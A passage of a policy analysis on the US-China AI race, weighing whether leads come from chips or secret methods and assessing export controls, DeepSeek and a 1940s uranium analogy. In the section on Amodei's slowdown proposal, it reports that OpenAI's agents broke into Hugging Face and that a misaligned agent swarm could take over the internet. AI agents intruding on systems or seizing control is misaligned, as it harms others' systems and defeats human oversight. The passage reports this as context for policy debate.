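Enmity always adds to the danger, and extra teams usually do. A higher µ reduces it, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by taking risks. Surprisingly, the race is also more dangerous when teams can see each other's capabilities, except in the last row, where enmity and µ are both low and this knowledge makes the race safer. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a race is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. When teams can also see each other's capabilities, two strong teams that are close together will both take risks.

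### When information about rivals helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. With performance defined as capability minus safety, the chance of winning is:

**exp(m × own performance) / [exp(m × own performance) + exp(m × rival's performance)]**

The number m is the race's decisiveness. If m is 0, chance alone decides the winner, and as m grows the model approaches the one by Armstrong and colleagues. In the main worked example, with high enmity, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. When m is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65% of the time. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small advantage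 is very likely to win.

The historical cases fit loosely. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its intercontinental missile force, and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and set off no race with its rivals. But these cases are better evidence of how fast states armed than of how much safety they gave up. The atomic bomb is a closer match. As late as 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States put speed ahead of safety once success looked more certain, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany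 would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

### What rivals can see

A lead from chips is closer to the case where everyone knows everyone's capability, because satellites can find a large data centre and analysts can estimate how many chips the factories make, though smuggling makes the count less certain. A lead from secrets is closer to the case where each side knows only its own capability, because outsiders can't count a company's methods. Neither model separates chips from methods, so applying them to AI requires several inferences.

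Secrecy probably causes more surprises than scale does. A large cluster takes a long time to build, so rivals get some warning, but they may not learn of a new method until a model comes out. Anthropic's December disclosure gives this some support. Outsiders had overestimated the compute behind its models, so anyone who judged the company by its hardware misjudged how it was advancing.

Secrets also make rivals easier to overestimate. Suppose a country knows it has ten times its rival's compute. If their methods are equally efficient and g is 12, it leads by 11 months. But if the rival's private methods might be anywhere from a tenth to ten times as efficient as its own, the lead could be anywhere from 22 months to zero. A cautious government would prepare for zero, much as the United States prepared for the worst case with Soviet missiles. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*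 warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. Tests of released models considerably reduce the uncertainty, so the worst fears will probably be about models a rival hasn't released.

A rival gains more from spying when the lead comes from secrets, because it can use stolen notes at once, whereas spying on a data centre does not give it chips. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. The first model implies that if a theft halves the lead and both sides know it, the leader's safety level halves too.

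Chips are the easier target for sabotage, but an attacker would have to destroy a great many. By the lead formula, destroying half of the leader's compute shortens its lead by only 3.3 months when g is 12, and erasing a tenfold advantage means destroying 90% of the leader's compute. The leader's staff would still know the methods. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that any US project to build superintelligence faces a dilemma, because rivals will keep pace if they can steal its research and may attack it if they can't. Strict security also tends to concentrate such a project in fewer places, which makes a single strike more effective.

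A lead from either scale or secrets can push up spending on compute. Rivals who can see each other's data centres have a reason to match each other's orders, but they can also see when the other side has stopped building. A country that fears hidden methods has no such signal and may keep buying chips as insurance. This too is inference, since no source measures how much of today's spending comes from fear of a rival's secrets.

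American companies can all buy the same chips, so the race among them probably depends more on methods, which makes it closer. In the earlier examples, a tenfold compute advantage gave a lead of 11.1 months, while six months of secrecy gave a lead of 2.7 months. A follower that skips two months of safety testing closes most of the 2.7-month gap but less than a fifth of the 11.1-month gap. A company that trails because of methods therefore has more to gain from skipping safety testing than a country that trails because of chips.

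Letting rivals see each other's chips can help or do harm, depending on how decisive they think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that expecting rapid progress is a sign of believing that small advantages matter a lot. If so, the recent acceleration may be pushing the United States and China towards seeing the race as so decisive that this information does harm.

### Using a lead as a safety margin

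Anthropic argues in its *2028* paper that a close race would push companies to release AI systems without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The first claim agrees with the model, in which a larger lead lets the leader be safer.

Amodei built his September proposal on the same idea. He called for slower growth in capabilities because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as those agents but more capable could take over the entire internet. Under his proposal, companies in democracies would first embed outside evaluators, then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would help where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic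 governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk.

The plan would keep China short of chips in the meantime. The essay asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls," and calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

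According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei accepts that without China's agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If a country is eight months ahead and halves its pace while its rival keeps going at full speed, the rival catches up after 16 months. The leader gains eight months for safety work, and no other schedule would gain more. The current lead of perhaps four to eight months is therefore too short for the year or two that Amodei wants. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would be enough.

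Followers might slow down too if they depend on American models. *America First* suggests that coordination among US laboratories could then slow the frontier without losing their lead, but describes this as speculation.

### Does seeking a lead provoke the race?

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI," Stan reports. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei openly seeks to widen the American lead while saying he will eventually need China's cooperation. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will actually slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it continues.

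Both men spoke to the state-run Global Times, which is unlikely to print a Chinese expert who favours American chip controls. But American critics make similar points. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but argues that an overwhelming American lead could prompt Chinese leaders to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race would make a Taiwan crisis more likely to turn into war.

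Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, object that the plan is too soft. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium.

In the formula for the leader's safety, Anthropic expects controls to increase the lead, while the critics expect them to increase enmity. If controls raise the lead from 0.3 to 0.45 but also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.6. Nobody has measured enmity on such a scale, but for the critics to be right, enmity has to grow by at least the same proportion as the lead, so evidence that China resents the controls isn't enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier model in which a larger gap makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. In a very hostile race, then, a large lead may do harm even if the controls add no hostility.

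Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons against it. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might go to war to stop it. Losing control of such a system would be catastrophic, and whoever did control it could overpower the country's democratic institutions. A rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare any time for safety.

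They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the required chance would rise to one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common belief in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins. People who believe this would value racing alone at well above 2. The argument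 is therefore most convincing to those who already think winning would be dangerous, and it applies much more to superintelligence than to today's models.

### Which lead makes a slowdown easier?

A mutual slowdown is easier to check if leads come from chips. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which other countries can already observe. They draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Inspectors can count chips without learning much else, but to check training methods they would have to read a laboratory's code, which would expose the secrets behind its lead.

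Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control becomes harder if better algorithms make training runs much smaller. Anthropic's disclosure makes that concession much more important.

A lead that comes from chips probably also makes an agreement easier to reach, for two reasons inferred from the lead formula. A leader that slows its research still has its data centres and can speed up again if the agreement fails, whereas its secrets keep leaking while it waits. Chips are also more useful in bargaining, because the United States could license more of them to China in stages and stop if China cheated, but it couldn't take back a method it had shared.

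Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. A lead from chips makes a deal harder to reach, because a freeze on compute would lock in the follower's disadvantage.

*The IAEA Solution* models an exchange in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, the exchange prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. A leader with useful secrets could offer the safer ones, and a leader with chips could offer some of them. Amodei's plan would keep the export controls during the talks, which rules out offering chips. China would then have to slow down in return for greater safety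 and whatever else Washington would give.

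## What goes wrong when policy assumes the wrong answer?

Nobody can yet say how much of the US lead comes from chips and how much from methods, but governments have to set policy anyway. The table shows what follows when they guess right or wrong.

| | The government guards chips | The government guards secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The lead comes from compute | The follower stays short of chips, and the lead lasts as long as the controls work | The follower buys the chips it needs, while the leader loses talent and outside scrutiny |
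| The lead comes from secrets | The follower learns the methods and catches up cheaply, and compute thresholds miss efficient models | Methods stay private for longer, and chip sales do little harm |

Suppose a leader's only advantage is a training recipe that lets it use an eighth of the compute. Chip controls don't stop an employee from leaving with the experiment logs, and a rival that gets them needs no more hardware than it already has. Compute thresholds fail too, because the leader can use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would otherwise take 4 × 10^26, which keeps it under California's line of 10^26. Once the recipe spreads, other developers can also stay under the line. Chatham House thinks US policy already makes this mistake by treating chips as a permanent chokepoint.

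If the lead comes from compute but the government guards secrets, vetting and citizenship rules slow research, and companies withhold evidence from the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Meanwhile, officials who see little harm in chip sales let the rival catch up by buying chips. Washington had begun to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of them to enter from Hong Kong. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at raw arithmetic, so that shipment had more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

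Restricting access to finished models can also send customers to foreign rivals. The day after the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to Lawfare, Z.ai advertised it as available to anyone in any country.

### What each mistake costs in months

In the earlier example, an eightfold advantage in effective compute gives a lead of 10 months when g is 12. Suppose the government fully protects whatever it guards and loses whatever it neglects, so the follower ends up with either the same chips or the same methods as the leader.

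| Source of the eightfold advantage | Months kept by guarding only chips | Months kept by guarding only secrets |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 10 | 0 |
| All secrets | 0 | 10 |
| Fourfold compute, twofold secrets | 6.7 | 3.3 |

If a government is 70% sure that the whole lead comes from compute, guarding chips preserves 7 months of the lead on average and guarding secrets preserves 3. But there is also a 30% chance that guarding chips preserves none of it. If the lead comes from both compute and secrets, a wrong guess loses less of it, since even the worse policy preserves 3.3 months.

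Neither policy would work perfectly, and one would probably work better than the other. Suppose chip controls save half of the months of lead that depend on chips, while security saves only a quarter of the months that depend on methods, because rivals rediscover the rest or infer it from products. Guarding chips would then save 5 months of a 10-month lead that came entirely from compute, and guarding secrets would save 2.5 months of one that came entirely from secrets. On these guesses, a government that can adopt only one policy should guard chips unless it puts the chance that the lead comes entirely from secrets above two thirds. The measured gap with China doesn't justify that much confidence, since the difference in national compute could explain all of it.

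Guarding secrets can also shorten the lead directly. In the earlier example, a citizens-only rule shortens it by 0.8 months a year by slowing US research and speeding up China's. After three years the loss is 2.4 months, almost as much as the 2.5 months that security would save if the lead came entirely from secrets. Chip controls don't slow the leader's research in this way. They reduce sales and give China more reason to make its own chips, but the formula includes neither effect.

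### Which mistakes can a government undo?

In an interview with ChinaTalk soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he worried more about chips that Chinese companies own than chips they rent. A provider can cut off a rented cluster at once, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. A company that owns enough chips can make "model after model."

The effect of a single sale fades. A sale that doubles a follower's compute shortens the leader's lead by 3.3 months when g is 12. If the follower's other compute then grows fourfold in a year, the chips from that sale add only a quarter to that other compute and shorten the lead by 1.1 months. After two years of such growth, they shorten it by 0.3 months. Any methods the follower discovered with those chips may be useful for longer.

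A ban isn't fully reversible either. Washington licensed some H200 sales, but Beijing has urged companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. The Singapore economist Tan Kong Yam told Kok and colleagues that China has learned not to depend on the goodwill of American business leaders. If so, lifting controls later may not bring back the customers Nvidia lost.

A leak cannot be undone, but the damage is limited if rivals would soon have found the method themselves. If they would have needed six months and the leak comes after two, the leader loses four months of exclusive use. The loss is greater for experiment logs and data recipes because they take longer to reproduce.

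Losing a researcher can do more lasting damage, because researchers who leave also take their ability to find new methods, which stays useful after what they remember goes out of date. Even if a government quickly withdraws a visa rule that made researchers leave, it can't order them to return.

Thresholds are the easiest to correct, because the EU and California both have procedures for updating theirs. But lowering a threshold is too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A threshold that is too low mainly burdens companies with unnecessary tests and paperwork, and lawmakers can end that by raising it. Starting with a low threshold and light duties is therefore safer when lawmakers are unsure.

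### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within days people cited it both as proof that chip controls had failed and as a reason to tighten them. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at rental prices. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with the 30.84 million GPU hours Meta used, on better chips, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which did not outperform V3.

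Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up China's AI development. American engineers with plenty of compute feel little pressure to use it efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers had to find more efficient methods. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the methods. DeepSeek's design choices offer some support for this. US rules had limited how fast the H800 could exchange data with other chips, and many of DeepSeek's innovations suit chips with that limit.

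Amodei drew the opposite conclusion, writing in an essay that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago." He thought DeepSeek had made real innovations but had stayed on a familiar trend, in which the cost of a given quality of model falls about fourfold a year. Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes his judgement that DeepSeek had come close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. On that trend, the US models should have cost 2.2 to 3.2 times as much as DeepSeek's.

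Amodei also said the controls were never meant to keep a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek probably had about 50,000, by the estimate he cited, and some smuggling was inevitable. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to obtain unnoticed. 404 Media quotes his forecast that if China can't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in this view.

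CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes much of DeepSeek's success to a flaw in the first chip controls. In October 2022, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that fell just within the new limits. They didn't know that Nvidia could slow finished A100 chips by blowing tiny fuses on them, and the H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't block these chips until October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips close to the best available, so V3 is poor evidence that advanced chips don't matter. University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) similarly credits shrewd hardware buying and many small improvements, and finds no single breakthrough.

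The two sides disagree more about how scarcity affected the gap than about the facts. Even if chip controls pushed DeepSeek to find better methods, it published them and US companies soon began adapting them, so those methods cancel out of the lead formula. The controls backfired only if Chinese developers gained more in private efficiency, meaning efficiency their rivals don't share, than they lost in compute. If the controls halved their compute, for example, scarcity would have had to more than double their private efficiency.

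Later evidence mostly suggests that DeepSeek was short of chips and would have done better with more. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on a later model, reports reasoning scores comparable to GPT-5's but attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). In November it cut off long conversations for users who don't pay, according to reports cited in Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026). Researchers have also found signs that Chinese developers used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips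 (Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026)), which they would be unlikely to seek out if scarcity were good for them.

The Brookings argument has some support too. Huawei says its chips did part of the training for V4 Flash, and Fortune (2026) says Chinese developers learned to build cheaper models because chips were scarce. But neither shows that they progressed faster than they would have with more chips.

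Amodei's forecast hasn't come true so far. Chinese models were perhaps four to eight months behind in late 2026, not much different from the seven to ten months he gave for DeepSeek. But he assumed well-enforced controls, and SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted chips equivalent to roughly a million H100s have reached China. The Internet Governance Project (2026) says the debate has moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

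The November 2026 rule on rented computing should be a better test of whether scarcity helps. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate that data centres abroad supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Losing all of it would lengthen the US lead by 1.7 months if g is 12. Tencent has warned that its next generation of models could take longer, and DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a gap of up to nine months, which is about equal to today's gap plus the formula's 1.7 months. If enforcement is strict and the gap still hasn't widened by the end of 2027, the case that scarcity helps will look much stronger.

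### Uranium and secrecy, 1945–49

After the Second World War, the United States tried to protect its lead in nuclear weapons by controlling both materials and knowledge. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, chaired the Combined Development Trust, through which the United States and its partners bought up uranium ore. Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium. He accepted that total control was impossible, but thought the Soviet Union could exploit its poor ore only if "costs of production are completely disregarded," which the Soviet government was willing to do.

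| When | Who | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Groves | In about 20 years |
| October 1946 | US intelligence | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | US intelligence | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | US intelligence | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | US intelligence | The same |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts.

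Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, traces Groves's confidence to American industrialists, who told him that Soviet factories couldn't do the work. In 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union would need at least ten years even with complete American blueprints. He was in effect assuming that scale mattered and secrets had little value. But Walter Carpenter, the president of DuPont, had said in June 1945 that the Soviets could build a plutonium plant in "at least four or five years" if they had the basic plans. The first Soviet nuclear test came a little over four years after Carpenter's estimate.

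Congress relied on secrecy when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped the government from sharing weapons information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the American bomb. Britain decided in January 1947 to develop its own bomb and had to repeat years of work before testing it in October 1952. The two countries resumed full cooperation only in 1958. The law also came too late to keep the most important design from the Soviet Union, the main adversary. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945.

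The first Soviet atomic test came nearly four years before the date US intelligence thought most likely. If spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, as Emery-Xu and colleagues estimate, it accounts for at most about half the error. Misplaced confidence that the Soviets were short of uranium ore accounts for much of the rest.

Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) shows how that confidence led analysts to dismiss good evidence. In early 1947 they learned that a factory in Soviet-occupied Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. The calcium was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the quantity implied that the Soviets might be producing up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts rejected this because they believed the Soviet Union didn't have enough ore. Analysts of AI could make the same mistake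 if they find that a rival's model is better than their count of its chips would allow, and assume without checking that the company must have copied it.

The comparison has limits. The Soviet Union could make up for poor ore by spending more, but money alone doesn't quickly produce an advanced chip factory. A few bombs gave the Soviet Union much of what it wanted, but by the time an AI follower reaches today's frontier, the leader may have moved on. AI companies also sell products that reveal how well their methods work, while the United States sold no such product. The case is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about a chokepoint, but it doesn't show whether chips are a better chokepoint than uranium.

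### How chip controls and secrecy affect each other

Scarce chips make stolen methods more valuable, except for methods that work well only in very large training runs. Suppose a method halves the compute a follower needs, saving it $1 billion. If controls double the price of chips, the same method saves $2 billion. A government that tightens chip controls should therefore expect more attempts to steal methods.

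Secrecy makes chips more valuable. If efficiency triples every year and methods leak after six months, a follower needs 1.7 times the leader's compute to stay level. If they leak after a year, the follower needs three times the leader's compute and has more reason to smuggle chips or rent them through intermediaries.

Since November 2026, Chinese developers have faced U.S. government restrictions on chips at the same time as American AI companies have cut off their access to model outputs, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. With both limited, developers have a harder time substituting one for the other, but model weights also become a more attractive target for theft.

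Protecting weights is worthwhile whether leads come from secrets or scale, because a thief who takes the leader's model wipes out the whole lead at once. Acting against the fraudulent accounts that distillers use is also worthwhile in both cases. Vetting the few dozen people who know a breakthrough's details takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if secrets turn out to matter less than chips. Capability tests work in either case too, and checks on who uses large clusters help to enforce chip controls and find the developers who should take those tests.

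Governments can also pay to find out which answer is right. Suppose the lead is equally likely to come entirely from compute or entirely from secrets, and chip controls and security are as leaky as in the example above. A government limited to one policy would guard chips and save 2.5 months on average. Knowing the source in advance would raise the average to 3.75 months. Companies could supply much of the missing evidence by giving officials confidential figures on their research compute and on how efficiently their models train. This would cost far less than guarding the wrong asset.
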